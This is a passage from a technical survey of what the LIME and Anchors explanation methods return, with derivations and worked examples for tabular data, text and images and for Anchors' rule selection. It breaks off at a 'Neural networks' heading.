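where $\mathbb{E}_\pi$ is an average that takes the weights into account. LIME's coefficient for a piece is the average output of the copies that have it, minus the average output of the copies that lack it. This holds for tabular data at any bandwidth and for images at a large one. Text needs a longer formula.

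### A bandwidth that hides a feature

Numbers such as a patient's age can't survive or disappear like the words of a text, so the tabular version of LIME first divides them into ranges. Garreau and von Luxburg (2020), in *Explaining the Explainer*, studied a slightly simplified form of it:

1. Divide each feature's range into four boxes that hold a quarter of the training data each.
2. For every copy and every feature, choose a box at random and draw a value inside it from a normal distribution cut off at the box's edges.
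3. Give the copy $z$ the weight $\exp(-\|z-x\|^2/2\nu^2)$, where $\nu$ is the bandwidth.
4. Set $z'_j$ to 1 if the copy's value of feature $j$ lies in the same box as the input's, and to 0 otherwise. Fit the regression to these ones and zeros.

The explanation then refers to a range, such as a body-mass index between 27 and 32, instead of to the feature as a whole.

Suppose that the model is linear, $f(x)=\sum_j w_jx_j+b$, and that each feature in the training data has a normal distribution with mean $\mu_j$ and standard deviation $\sigma$. The weighted copies then also have a normal distribution, with mean and variance

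$$m_j=\frac{\nu^2\mu_j+\sigma^2x_j}{\nu^2+\sigma^2},\qquad s^2=\frac{\nu^2\sigma^2}{\nu^2+\sigma^2}.$$

The mean $m_j$ lies between the average of the data and the input's own value, and moves towards the input as the bandwidth shrinks. Let $q_j^-$ and $q_j^+$ be the edges of the input's box, $g_j$ the density of this distribution, and $\alpha_j$ the probability that it gives to the box. Garreau and von Luxburg's theorem is

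$$\beta_j=w_j\cdot\frac{-\theta_j}{\alpha_j(1-\alpha_j)},\qquad \theta_j=s^2\bigl[g_j(q_j^+)-g_j(q_j^-)\bigr].$$

The fraction is the weighted mean of feature $j$ inside the box minus its weighted mean outside. The difference of averages above gives the same result for a linear model. A feature with $w_j=0$ gets a coefficient of zero.

Garreau and von Luxburg tried this on $f(x)=10x_1-10x_2$, with eight further features that the model ignores. At a bandwidth of 1, LIME's coefficients were about 11.4 for $x_1$ and −4.1 for $x_2$, and the other eight were zero up to sampling noise. LIME found the right features and signs, but its two coefficients differ in size by a factor of almost three even though the model's weights are equal in size. They differ because the mean of $x_1$ inside its box was 1.14 higher than outside, compared with 0.41 for $x_2$. By the theorem, each coefficient is proportional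 to the model's weight for that feature, but the factor varies between features, so LIME can rank features differently from their weights.

At a bandwidth of 0.53, the coefficient of $x_2$ was zero. The model had not changed, and $x_1$ still had a clearly non-zero coefficient. To see why, note that $\theta_j$ is zero when the density is equally high at both edges of the box, which happens when $m_j$ is exactly in the middle. Setting $m_j=(q_j^-+q_j^+)/2$ and solving for the bandwidth gives

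$$\nu_{\text{crit}}^2=\sigma^2\,\frac{2x_j-q_j^--q_j^+}{q_j^-+q_j^+-2\mu_j}.$$

A critical bandwidth exists only if the right-hand side is positive, that is, if the middle of the box lies between the average of the data and the input's value.

For example, take a feature with mean 0, standard deviation 1 and weight 10. The box just above the mean runs from 0 to 0.674, so its middle is 0.337. If the input's value is 0.43, the theorem gives these coefficients:

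| Bandwidth | Mean of the weighted copies | LIME's coefficient |
|---|---|---|
| Very large | 0 | 4.3 |
| 1 | 0.215 | 1.8 |
| 0.52 | 0.337 | 0 |
| 0.3 | 0.394 | −1.4 |

Below the critical bandwidth, the coefficient has the wrong sign because most of the weighted copies outside the box lie above it, which makes the feature's mean higher outside than inside. A user who sees −1.4 would conclude that this value of the feature lowers the output compared with other values nearby. That is true in a limited sense of the copies LIME generated, but the model's output rises with the feature everywhere.

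The theorem also shows that LIME's linear approximation stays inaccurate at the input. Its prediction there approaches the model's output at the weighted mean of the box, which is generally a different point. In the example with a bandwidth of 1, that mean is 0.33 and the input is 0.43, so the prediction is about 1.0 too low however many copies LIME uses. The model is linear, so a perfect linear approximation exists, but LIME can't recover it because the ones and zeros only record the box, not the exact values. *From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation* (2024) proves that without boxes, and under idealised assumptions, LIME recovers a linear model's weights as the number of copies grows.

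### The default version for tabular data

LIME's public code differs from the simplified version in two main ways. It estimates a separate mean and spread for each box from the training data, and it gives each copy the weight $\exp(-k/2\nu^2)$, where $k$ is the number of features for which the copy and the input lie in different boxes. *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* (Garreau and von Luxburg, 2020) analyses this default version for any model with bounded output. Its formula rearranges to the difference of averages above.

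The most reassuring result is that LIME gives a coefficient of exactly zero to any feature the model ignores. LIME draws each feature independently, so a copy's box for an ignored feature is unrelated to the model's output, and the two averages are equal. This holds for any bounded model, even if the ignored feature is strongly correlated with one the model uses. For example, if a model uses annual income and ignores monthly income, LIME gives monthly income a coefficient of zero, whereas AXE gives both features the same score.

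Garreau and von Luxburg also prove that if the outputs of two models never differ by more than some amount, their LIME coefficients differ by at most a fixed multiple of that amount. The outputs must be this close even on the artificial combinations of values that LIME creates by drawing features independently. The classifiers built to hide a protected attribute from LIME exploit such combinations, so the guarantee doesn't protect against these classifiers.

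The formula depends on the input only through which boxes its values fall in. Two patients whose values all fall in the same boxes therefore get the same explanation, even if the model gives them quite different outputs. Almost identical patients can also get very different explanations if a box edge separates them. Garreau and von Luxburg suggest that this could explain the instability that Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola observed in LIME's explanations.

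For a linear model, the formula becomes

$$\beta_j=w_j\times\bigl(\text{mean of the input's box}-\text{average of the other boxes' means}\bigr).$$

The bandwidth has dropped out, because all the other boxes along a feature have the same weight. The disappearance at 0.53 therefore can't happen in the default version. But the number of boxes can have the same effect. Let the training data be spread evenly between −10 and 10, and let the input's value be 1:

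- With four boxes, the means are −7.5, −2.5, 2.5 and 7.5. The input is in the third box, so LIME returns $w_j\times\bigl(2.5-(-0.83)\bigr)=3.33\,w_j$.
- With five boxes, the means are −8, −4, 0, 4 and 8. The input is in the middle box, so LIME returns $w_j\times(0-0)=0$, whatever the weight.

In an experiment of this kind with ten features, Garreau and von Luxburg changed the number of boxes from four to five, and all ten coefficients fell to about zero. Four is the default, so most users will avoid this case. But any feature whose input value lies in a box with an average close to that of the other boxes will get a small coefficient. Whether a value counts as average depends on the number of boxes, which weakens the defense that average values deserve little credit, as in Shapley values.

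The formula also shows that, with boxes, LIME's coefficient for a linear model is closer to the Shapley value $w_j(x_j-\mathbb{E}[x_j])$ than to the slope it returns without them, because it compares the input's range with the rest of the data. For a patient whose body-mass index is well below average, this coefficient will usually be negative even though the model's weight for the index is positive. Anyone comparing LIME with another explainer therefore needs to know whether LIME used boxes. This comparison with the rest of the data may also partly explain why, in Akhavan Rahnama and colleagues' experiment, LIME agreed better with $w_jx_j$ on standardised features than on min-max-scaled ones. On standardised features, $w_jx_j$ also measures the distance from the average, whereas on min-max-scaled features it measures the distance from the minimum. But SHAP should have shown the same pattern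 and didn't, so this is at most a partial explanation.

The bandwidth still matters for non-linear models. On a kernel regressor (a smooth model) trained to predict wine quality, Garreau and von Luxburg found a feature whose coefficient changed sign as the bandwidth varied. They recommend a large bandwidth and consider the default satisfactory.

### Decision trees and credit for alignment

A decision tree on numerical features divides the input space into rectangles and makes one prediction in each. LIME's explanation is linear in the model, so the tree's explanation can be built from those of simpler models that each output 1 inside one rectangle and 0 elsewhere. The tree's explanation is the sum of these, each multiplied by the prediction in its rectangle. A forest's explanation is the average of its trees' explanations.

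Take two features with four boxes each, and a model that outputs 1 only if both features are in their top box. With a large bandwidth, the difference of averages gives:

| Box of $x_1$ | Box of $x_2$ | Model's output | Coefficient of $x_1$ | Coefficient of $x_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top | Top | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Top | Bottom | 0 | 0.25 | −0.08 |
| Bottom | Bottom | 0 | −0.08 | −0.08 |

In the first row, a quarter of the copies with $x_1$ in the top box also have $x_2$ there and get an output of 1, while copies with $x_1$ elsewhere always get 0. The difference in average output is therefore 0.25, and it is the same for $x_2$. The third row is also reasonable, since both features keep the output at 0.

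The problem is in the second row, where the input is far from the rectangle and the model is completely flat around it, yet $x_1$ gets as much credit as it does inside the rectangle. Garreau and von Luxburg call such coefficients artefacts. They arise because LIME measures distance only by counting the features that are in a different box. Here only $x_2$ is in a different box from the rectangle, and it makes no difference whether it is one box away or three. At the default bandwidth, the credit for $x_1$ is about a third smaller than for an input inside the rectangle, but it doesn't disappear. Sarpong and Commey conclude more generally that locality is a modelling assumption about which altered inputs stand in for nearby cases, not simply a matter of geometry.

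Whether the positive sign on $x_1$ is wrong depends on what the coefficient is supposed to mean. If features vary independently and evenly, the Shapley value of $x_1$ in the second row is also positive, at 0.09, because knowing that $x_1$ is in its top box makes an output of 1 more likely. LIME's ranking of $x_1$ above $x_2$ is harder to defend, since the Shapley value of $x_2$ is larger in magnitude, at −0.16, and $x_2$ is the only feature that could change the output on its own.

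Garreau and von Luxburg found the same artefacts with Gaussian kernels, which are smooth bumps instead of rectangles. They expect the artefacts to matter less with many features, because an input is then less likely to line up with a rectangle, and they suggest a distance that takes the actual values into account. For trees, the effect depends on the number of features that define each rectangle, because LIME ignores unused features. A rectangle defined by two features has the coefficients in the table however many other features the data has. The artefacts therefore affect shallow trees most, since few features define their rectangles.

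### Words in a text

LIME for text needs no boxes, because a word is either present or absent. Mardaoui and Garreau (2021) studied the default version in *An Analysis of LIME for Text Data*. For a document with $d$ distinct words, LIME draws a number from 1 to $d$ uniformly at random and deletes that many distinct words. It deletes every occurrence of a chosen word, so if "good" appears ten times, all ten disappear. Anchors, by contrast, treats each occurrence separately.

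The weight of a copy depends only on the share of distinct words that LIME deleted. With the default bandwidth of 0.25, a copy missing half of the distinct words gets a weight of 0.50, and one missing 90% gets 0.02.

The deletions aren't independent. LIME deletes few words from some copies and many from others, so a copy that still has one word probably has many others too. In a long document, the share of words that survive is spread evenly between 0 and 1. If the share is $u$, then $p$ particular words all survive with probability $u^p$, so the overall probability is

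$$\int_0^1u^p\,du=\frac{1}{p+1}.$$

One word survives in half of the copies, and two particular words both survive in a third of them, instead of the quarter that independence would give. This makes $\Sigma$ harder to invert. Mardaoui and Garreau show that

$$\beta_j=\frac{1}{c_d}\Bigl(\sigma_1\mathbb{E}[\pi f]+\sigma_2\mathbb{E}[\pi z'_jf]+\sigma_3\sum_{k\ne j}\mathbb{E}[\pi z'_kf]\Bigr),$$

where $\pi$ is the weight of a copy, and the constants $c_d$, $\sigma_1$, $\sigma_2$ and $\sigma_3$ depend only on the number of distinct words and the bandwidth. With a large bandwidth, every weight approaches 1. For a long document, $\sigma_1/c_d$ and $\sigma_3/c_d$ are then close to $-6/d$, and $\sigma_2/c_d$ is close to 6. The formula simplifies to

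$$\beta_j\approx6\Bigl(\mathbb{E}[z'_jf]-\frac1d\sum_{k\neq j}\mathbb{E}[z'_kf]\Bigr).$$

LIME compares the model's output when word $j$ is present with a typical value of the same quantity for the other words.

**A rule that requires several words.** Suppose that the model outputs 1 if $p$ particular words are all present, and 0 otherwise. For a required word, $\mathbb{E}[z'_jf]$ is the probability that all $p$ words survive, which is $1/(p+1)$. For any other word it is the probability that this word and the $p$ required ones all survive, which is $1/(p+2)$. Nearly all words in a long document are of the latter sort, so the average in the formula is also close to $1/(p+2)$. Each required word therefore gets

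$$\beta_j\approx6\left(\frac{1}{p+1}-\frac{1}{p+2}\right)=\frac{6}{(p+1)(p+2)},$$

and every other word gets approximately zero. The coefficients are 1 for a rule with one word, 0.5 each for two words and 0.3 each for three. If a model calls a long review positive whenever it contains both "not" and "bad", LIME gives 0.5 to each of them.

Linearity extends this to small decision trees. In Mardaoui and Garreau's example, the model outputs 1 if a restaurant review contains "food", or if it contains both "about" and "everything". Writing $z'_1$, $z'_2$ and $z'_3$ for the presence of the three words, the model is

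$$f=z'_1+(1-z'_1)z'_2z'_3=z'_1+z'_2z'_3-z'_1z'_2z'_3.$$

"Food" gets $1-0.3=0.7$, and the other two words get $0.5-0.3=0.2$ each. This makes sense because "food" is enough by itself, while each of the others needs another word to be present. Mardaoui and Garreau observed the same pattern when they ran LIME on a review with 35 distinct words. Words near the root of the tree got more weight, and words not in the tree got almost none.

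The bandwidth affects these numbers but not their order. For a long document, the exact formula with the default bandwidth gives each word about 0.63 in a two-word rule and 0.43 in a three-word rule. "Food" then gets 0.57, and the other two words still get 0.20.

Mardaoui and Garreau could not prove that LIME always gives a coefficient of exactly zero to a word the model ignores, as it does to an ignored feature in tabular data, and their formulas imply that it doesn't. For a rule with two words and a large bandwidth, every other word gets $-1/\bigl(d(d-1)\bigr)$, where $d$ is the number of distinct words in the document. With 30 distinct words, that is about −0.001, which is too small to mislead anyone and much smaller than the sampling noise in a typical run.

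**A linear model.** Many text classifiers work on a numerical encoding called *TF-IDF*. A word's value is its *multiplicity*, the number of times it occurs in the document, times a weight that is larger for rarer words. The default encoding then divides all values by a common number so that their squares add up to 1. Let $t_j$ be the value of word $j$ in the original document, and let the model be the sum of these values multiplied by the weights $w_j$. Mardaoui and Garreau find that

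$$\beta_j\approx1.36\,w_jt_j.$$

One might expect a factor of 1. It is larger because deleting other words raises the values of those that remain, so that their squares still add up to 1. In copies that keep word $j$, LIME has deleted a third of the document on average, and the value of $j$ rises by a factor of about $1/\sqrt{1-1/3}=1.22$. In copies that keep both $j$ and some other word, LIME has deleted a quarter, and the factor is about $1/\sqrt{1-1/4}=1.15$. Word $j$ survives in half of the copies and both words survive in a third, so the formula above gives

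$$6\left(\frac{1.22}{2}-\frac{1.15}{3}\right)w_jt_j\approx1.36\,w_jt_j.$$

The factor is based on a rough approximation, but its exact value matters little. Mardaoui and Garreau replace the average of $1/\sqrt{\cdot}$ with $1/\sqrt{\cdot}$ of the average, which they acknowledge gives too low a value. For a long document in which no word dominates, exact averaging gives a factor of 1.6 with an infinite bandwidth and about 1.3 with the default one. The underestimate therefore nearly cancels the error from assuming an infinite bandwidth, which would explain why their formula matched their runs at the default bandwidth so well, a result that surprised them.

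The factor is the same for every word as long as no single word dominates the document. LIME therefore ranks words by $w_jt_j$, their actual contributions to the model's output. If two words have the same weight and are equally rare in the corpus, one that appears often in the document gets a larger coefficient than one that appears once. This is a better result than for tabular data, where each feature has its own factor.

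For text, the choice of bandwidth can still reverse the sign of a coefficient. In one review that Mardaoui and Garreau give as an example, the word "came" had a negative coefficient at a bandwidth of about 0.1 and a positive one above 0.2. They know of no principled way to choose the bandwidth. *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* (2024) later applied their general formula to a small neural network with an attention layer.

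### Patches of an image

For images, LIME divides the picture into *superpixels*, patches of similar colour. In each copy, it keeps each superpixel with probability one half and paints over the others, by default with their own average colour. Garreau and Mardaoui (2021) derived the corresponding formula in *What Does LIME Really See in Images?* With a large bandwidth, a superpixel's coefficient is again the difference between the average output with the superpixel and without it.

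*On the Robustness of Removal-Based Feature Attributions* (2023) identifies this as a *Banzhaf value*, another rule from game theory. It averages a feature's effect over all sets of other features, weighting each set equally, whereas the Shapley value averages over the orders in which features are added. As the bandwidth shrinks to zero, LIME instead approaches occlusion, the drop in output when only that feature is removed.

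A model that detects a fixed shape shows how much these rules differ. Suppose the shape spreads over $p$ superpixels, and the model outputs 1 only if all of them are visible. If LIME keeps one of these superpixels, the other $p-1$ are all visible with probability $1/2^{p-1}$. If LIME removes it, the output is always 0. The coefficient is therefore $1/2^{p-1}$. The following values are for a large bandwidth, and in the case of text for a long document:

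| Pieces the model requires | LIME, text | LIME, images | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 0.3 | 0.25 | 0.33 |
| 4 | 0.2 | 0.125 | 0.25 |

Occlusion would give 1 to every required piece. Sarpong and Commey point out that LIME's weights don't satisfy the axioms behind Shapley values. In the table, for example, the Shapley values for three required pieces add up to the full output of 1, while LIME's coefficients add up to 0.9 for text and 0.75 for images. All the methods find the right pieces, so the differences matter only when comparing the numbers across documents or images. An image coefficient of 0.125 could mean that a superpixel has a weak influence, or that it is one of four required superpixels. Garreau and Mardaoui also note that a superpixel counts fully even if only a tiny part of the shape falls inside it.

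If the model is linear, with weight $w_u$ for pixel $u$, the coefficient of a superpixel $J$ is exactly

$$\sum_{u\in J}w_u(x_u-\bar x_u),$$

where $\bar x_u$ is the replacement colour. The bandwidth has no effect. But the choice of replacement does, and it can hide an important patch. Suppose the model gives every pixel in a patch of sky the same weight because it responds to the sky's brightness. LIME's default replacement is the patch's own average colour, and the differences from an average add up to zero. The coefficient is therefore zero no matter how strongly the model responds to the sky. Painting removed patches black avoids this, at the cost of hiding patches that are already dark.

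Garreau and Mardaoui used the linear formula to connect LIME with integrated gradients. If a model is smooth, its average gradient along the path from the original image to the replacement provides a linear approximation of it. Inserting that approximation into the formula gives the integrated gradients, added up over each superpixel. They tested the connection on 1,000 images per network. For each image, they took the five superpixels with the highest positive coefficients under each method and computed the *Jaccard similarity*, the size of the overlap of the two sets divided by the size of their union:

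| Network | Images | Jaccard similarity |
|---|---|---|
| One hidden layer | CIFAR-10 | 0.99 |
| 4 layers | CIFAR-10 | 0.81 |
| 12 layers | CIFAR-10 | 0.71 |
| MobileNetV2, 88 layers | ImageNet challenge | 0.43 |
| InceptionV3, 159 layers | ImageNet challenge | 0.35 |

Even a score of 0.35, which corresponds to two or three shared superpixels out of five, is far above the roughly 0.05 expected from a random choice among 60. The coefficients, however, differed considerably. The connection fails completely for tree-based models because their output is flat almost everywhere, so their gradients are zero.

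### How closely a real run follows the formulas

The closed forms describe the limit of infinitely many copies. By default, LIME uses 5,000 for tabular data and text, and 1,000 for images. Each paper proves that its formula is accurate with enough copies, but the proof can require impractically many. For a review with 30 distinct words and the default bandwidth, Mardaoui and Garreau's theorem requires more than $10^{80}$ copies. Their bound becomes extremely large for small bandwidths and grows as the ninth power of the number of distinct words. The bound that *GLIME* (2023) proves for a related sampling scheme also becomes extremely large for small bandwidths, and it grows exponentially with the number of features.

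The bounds give a number of copies that is sufficient but not necessary. When Mardaoui and Garreau ran LIME 100 times on the same review, the coefficients clustered around the predicted values with 5,000 copies but varied widely with 50. The proof establishes which values the coefficients approach as the number of copies grows, but the evidence that a default run gets close to them is experimental and comes from a modest number of examples.

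The analyses also leave out feature selection, although LIME usually restricts an explanation to a handful of features. For tabular data, this should make little difference to the coefficients of the remaining features, because LIME samples features independently, but it can matter for text. Suppose a model outputs how many of two particular words are present, so each word should have a coefficient of 1. If LIME can use only one of them, that word's coefficient also includes part of the other's effect, because LIME tends to keep or remove the two together. In a long document with a large bandwidth, the coefficient rises to 1.33.

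All the formulas assume an ordinary regression, but the default code adds a small penalty for large coefficients. With thousands of copies, the penalty is negligible unless the bandwidth is so small that nearly all copies have a weight close to zero. In that case, the penalty shrinks every coefficient towards zero. Garreau and von Luxburg give the default bandwidth for tabular data as $\sqrt{0.75d}$ for $d$ features, but *Beyond Linear Surrogates* (2025) gives it as $0.75\sqrt d$, which is about 13% smaller. The difference has no effect for a linear model, because the default formula doesn't depend on the bandwidth. For a tree, it slightly changes how much credit an input gets for lining up with a distant rectangle.

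## What Anchors returns for if-then rules and linear classifiers

A theory of LIME can give a formula for the number LIME assigns to each word, but a theory of Anchors has to predict which words end up in the set it returns. *A Sea of Words* (Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau, 2023) does this for text classifiers that use TF-IDF. On simple rules and linear classifiers, an idealised version of Anchors mostly picks sensible words, but it can leave out a word that the model requires if that word occurs often enough. The version used in practice matches the theory fairly well on short reviews but much less well on long ones.

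### How Anchors alters a text

By default, the published code of Ribeiro and colleagues makes many copies of the document and overwrites some of the words outside the candidate anchor with the token "UNK", for "unknown", rather than with similar words. For each position outside the anchor, the code randomly draws how many copies to change and then which ones. Lopardo and colleagues prove that this is equivalent to flipping a fair coin for each of these positions in every copy. Alibi, a software toolbox that includes Anchors, has the same default, according to Seldon's documentation page *alibi.explainers.anchors.anchor_text*.

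Let $m_j$ be the multiplicity of word $j$ in the document, and let the anchor contain $a_j$ of these occurrences. The number of times the word occurs in an altered copy is then

$$M_j=a_j+\mathrm{Bin}\bigl(m_j-a_j,\tfrac12\bigr),$$

where $\mathrm{Bin}(n,\tfrac12)$ is the number of heads in $n$ fair coin flips. "UNK" is not in the vocabulary of a TF-IDF encoding, so for these classifiers overwriting a word is the same as deleting it.

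### An exhaustive search in place of the approximate one

Any set of word positions could be an anchor, so a document of 30 words has more than a billion candidates. The published code can't try them all. At each step of its word-by-word search, it keeps sampling the leading candidates and their closest rivals until it can tell them apart to within a set margin. The result depends on the random samples, which makes it hard to analyse. Lopardo and colleagues therefore study *exhaustive Anchors*, which has a precise definition:

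1. Keep every non-empty candidate with a precision of at least 0.95.
2. Of these, keep the shortest, counting each occurrence of a word separately.
3. Of these, keep the ones with the highest precision.
4. If several remain, pick one at random.

Exhaustive Anchors uses the exact precision, which real code can only estimate. A stability theorem shows when using an estimate makes no difference. With the default threshold of 0.95, suppose that the chosen anchor has a precision of at least 0.9875 and that every other candidate left after step 2 has at most 0.9625. If the estimate is always within some $\delta<0.0125$ of the exact precision and the threshold is raised to $0.95+\delta$, the search still returns the same anchor. Without the higher threshold, an overestimate could let in a shorter candidate whose true precision is just below 0.95.

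For a document with $b$ words and $n$ copies per candidate, all the estimates are this accurate with probability at least $1-2^{b+1}e^{-2n\delta^2}$. The restaurant reviews in the paper's experiments average 11 words, and at that length the formula gives about 36,000 copies per candidate for 95% confidence. For the Yelp reviews, which average 133 words, it gives about 307,000. Fewer copies may be enough in practice.

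The theorem covers a search that tries every candidate with estimated precisions. It doesn't cover the published code, which skips most candidates and doesn't apply step 3. The evidence for that link is experimental. Lopardo and colleagues ran both searches on five kinds of model and measured the Jaccard similarity of the anchors:

| Model | Restaurant reviews | Yelp reviews |
|---|---|---|
| If-then rule | 1.00 | 1.00 |
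| Decision tree | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Random forest | 0.93 | 0.75 |
| Logistic regression | 0.90 | 0.71 |
| Perceptron (another linear classifier) | 0.87 | 0.68 |

The theory is therefore a good guide to the code for rules and trees, and a rougher one for linear classifiers on long texts.

### Words the model ignores

Exhaustive Anchors never includes a word that the model ignores. If an anchor contained such a word, dropping the word would leave the precision unchanged, because the model's output doesn't depend on whether the word is present. The shorter anchor would also pass the threshold, so step 2 would have eliminated the longer one.

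The argument has one gap, because the search must return at least one word. Suppose a model classifies every review as positive unless it contains "terrible", and the review being explained doesn't contain that word. Every altered copy is then positive, so every one-word anchor has a precision of 1. The search picks one of these words at random, although none of them affects the prediction. An explainer that could return an empty rule would avoid this.

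The published code doesn't guarantee this. Lopardo and colleagues set the weight of the word "indie" to zero in a logistic regression and ran the code 100 times on one document. The word appeared in four different anchors, though not often. They attribute this to the approximate search, and its settings make that plausible. Ribeiro and colleagues let the search accept a candidate whose precision is up to 0.1 below the best one's, and kept the ten best rules at each step. Seldon lists Alibi's defaults as a margin of 0.15 and one rule kept at each step. With only one rule, the search can't remove a word after adding it, so a word the model ignores can enter the anchor permanently whenever the useful words raise the precision by less than the margin.

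### A repeated word can disappear

Suppose that a model calls a review positive if it contains all of several required words. A required word that the anchor leaves out is missing from a copy only if all $m_j$ of its coins come up "delete", which has probability $2^{-m_j}$. The precision of an anchor $A$ is therefore

$$\mathrm{Prec}(A)=\prod_{j\ \text{required},\ j\notin A}\bigl(1-2^{-m_j}\bigr).$$

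Lopardo and colleagues take a model that requires "very" and "good". For the review "Food is very good!", the anchor is both words, as it should be. If "good" occurs once and "very" occurs $m$ times, the anchor consisting of "good" alone has a precision of $1-2^{-m}$:

| Occurrences of "very" | Precision of "good" alone | Anchor returned |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | "very", "good" |
| 2 | 0.75 | "very", "good" |
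| 3 | 0.875 | "very", "good" |
| 4 | 0.9375 | "very", "good" |
| 5 | 0.969 | "good" |

A fifth "very" raises the precision above 0.95, and "very" disappears from the explanation even though the model still requires it. The published code behaved the same way over 100 runs for each of the last two rows, with some random variation.

When several required words occur often, the search leaves out the most frequent ones first and continues for as long as the product stays above 0.95. Two words that occur six and five times can both disappear, since $(1-2^{-6})(1-2^{-5})=0.954$. If both occur five times, the product is only 0.938, so one of them has to stay. (The formula printed in the paper's proposition omits the multiplicities, but the proof in the appendix uses the right product.)

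The anchor "good" is still correct in a narrow sense, because 97% of the altered copies that keep "good" also keep at least one "very". But the rule can fail when a reader applies it to another review. For example, "The food was good" satisfies the anchor, but the model doesn't call it positive. The precision of 0.969 describes altered copies of one repetitive document and gives very little information about other documents that contain "good".

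A stricter threshold only postpones the problem. At 0.99, "very" would disappear at the seventh occurrence instead of the fifth. Deleting all occurrences of a word together, as LIME does, would solve it, because "very" would then remain in half of the copies however often it occurred. Replacing words with similar ones wouldn't help as long as each occurrence was still kept or replaced independently.

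Short texts mostly avoid this problem. In the restaurant reviews, a word typically occurs once and rarely more than three times. In the Yelp reviews, some words occur more than ten times and one occurs 75 times. Many of these repeated words are probably ones like "the", which a sensible classifier wouldn't require.

Exhaustive Anchors also behaves predictably when either of two rules is enough for a prediction. Suppose a review is positive if it contains "good", or if it contains both "not" and "bad", and that all three words are present. Lopardo and colleagues prove that the anchor is "good", the shorter of the two rules. If "good" occurs four times and "bad" once, the single word "not" has a precision of $1-2^{-5}=0.969$, because a copy almost always keeps at least one "good" or "bad". Both one-word anchors then pass the precision threshold, and only the comparison of precisions in step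 3 rules out "not". The published code doesn't make that comparison, although it picked the shorter rule in all four of the paper's test reviews. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) prove a more general result about decision trees in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*. An anchor restricts a tree's possible predictions elsewhere if the tree's depth is bounded, but if trees can be arbitrarily deep, it does so only when its precision is exactly 1.

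### Linear classifiers

A linear classifier adds up contributions from the words and predicts "positive" if the total is above zero. With TF-IDF values before normalisation, each occurrence of word $j$ adds $w_jv_j$ to the score. Here $w_j$ is the model's weight for the word and $v_j$ is its *inverse document frequency*, the rarity weight in TF-IDF:

$$v_j=\log\frac{N+1}{N_j+1}+1,$$

where $N$ is the number of documents in the corpus and $N_j$ the number that contain the word. In a corpus of 1,000 reviews, $v_j$ is 7.2 for a word that occurs in one review and 3.3 for a word that occurs in 100.

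In an altered copy, the score is a constant plus many independent coin flips, so in a long document it has approximately a normal distribution. Its mean and variance are

$$\mu_A=w_0+\tfrac12\sum_jw_jv_j(m_j+a_j),\qquad s_A^2=\tfrac14\sum_jw_j^2v_j^2(m_j-a_j),$$

where $w_0$ is the model's constant term. The precision is the probability that the score is above zero:

$$\mathrm{Prec}(A)\approx\Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu_A}{s_A}\right).$$

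Suppose, for example, that a logistic regression has a constant of 0.1 and that every word in a review occurs once. "Great" adds 1 to the score, "friendly" adds 0.6 and "slow" subtracts 0.6. Twenty other words add 0.2 each, and another twenty subtract 0.2 each. The total is 1.1, which corresponds to a 0.75 probability that the review is positive.

| Words kept | Mean score | Precision by the formula | Exact precision |
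|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.6 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| "slow" | 0.3 | 0.64 | 0.63 |
| "friendly" | 0.9 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| "great" | 1.1 | 0.93 | 0.93 |
| "great", "friendly" | 1.4 | 0.98 | 0.98 |

No single word reaches 0.95, so the anchor is "great" and "friendly".

Lopardo and colleagues prove a bound on the error of the approximation, but it is too loose to be useful. Even if every word occurs once and all contributions are the same size, the bound is $7.15/\sqrt d$ for $d$ distinct words, which falls below 0.01 only when $d$ exceeds 500,000. In their simulations, the approximation fits much better than the bound guarantees, even for small documents, as long as the anchor covers no more than half of the text.

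The approximation implies that the words in an anchor all have positive weights and that they enter in decreasing order of $w_jv_j$ until the precision passes the threshold. The proof also assumes that the constant $w_0$ isn't too negative.

Both properties also follow from comparing copies directly, without the approximation. Keeping "slow" in every copy can only lower the score, so dropping it from an anchor gives a shorter anchor that is at least as precise. The order follows from comparing two anchors. One always keeps "great" and uses a coin flip to decide whether to keep "friendly", and the other does the opposite. If the flip keeps the other word, both copies contain both words and score the same. If the flip deletes it, the copy with "great" scores higher. Keeping the word with the larger contribution therefore never makes the anchor less precise.

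If two words have the same weight, the rarer one comes first in the order. The number of times a word occurs doesn't affect its place, because each occurrence is a separate item with the same contribution. If "great" occurs three times and has the largest contribution, an anchor includes all three occurrences before any other word.

### How well the published code follows the order

To test the predicted order, Lopardo and colleagues trained logistic regressions on restaurant, Yelp and IMDB film reviews, with accuracies between 85% and 88%. They ran the published code ten times on each review that the model classified as positive. For an anchor with, say, three words, they computed its Jaccard similarity with the three words that have the largest $w_jv_j$. They also repeated the calculation for reviews on which the model was less confident:

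| Reviews included | Restaurants | Yelp | IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|
| All classified as positive | 0.69 | 0.35 | 0.32 |
| Model's probability below 0.85 | 0.78 | 0.74 | 0.45 |
| Model's probability below 0.75 | 0.82 | 0.80 | 0.59 |

The paper says these results confirm the theory. That is reasonable for the last row, but averages of 0.35 and 0.32 mean that on long reviews the code usually returned different words from the predicted ones.

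Lopardo and colleagues explain this by noting that confident predictions have many equally short anchors. Suppose the constant in the example above were 1.1 instead of 0.1, which would raise the model's probability to 0.89. The precision would then be 0.96 even with no words kept. "Great", "friendly" and each of the twenty words that add 0.2 would all be valid one-word anchors. Exhaustive Anchors would return "great", because step 3 selects the highest precision. The published code has no such step, so it could return any of them. According to Seldon, Alibi stops by default at the first valid anchor it finds. Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau (2023) note in *Understanding Post-hoc Explainers*, a shorter paper on the linear case, that the official code isn't designed to output the best anchor.

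A further experiment supports this explanation. The researchers lowered a trained model's constant step by step, which makes a positive prediction harder to maintain. The anchors grew longer, and the added words were those the theory predicted. When two words had almost the same contribution, such as "great" (207) and "amazing" (192), the code chose them about equally often.

Ties are probably not the only cause, since the similarity on IMDB is only 0.59 even when the model is unsure. In a long review, many candidates also have nearly the same precision. In the original example, "great" together with any of the twenty mildly positive words has a precision of about 0.94, and a modest number of samples can't reliably distinguish that from the threshold of 0.95.

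An anchor's words are least informative when the model is most confident. A one-word anchor for such a prediction may be one of dozens that would have met the precision threshold, and running the code several times is a simple way to check.

### Neural networks

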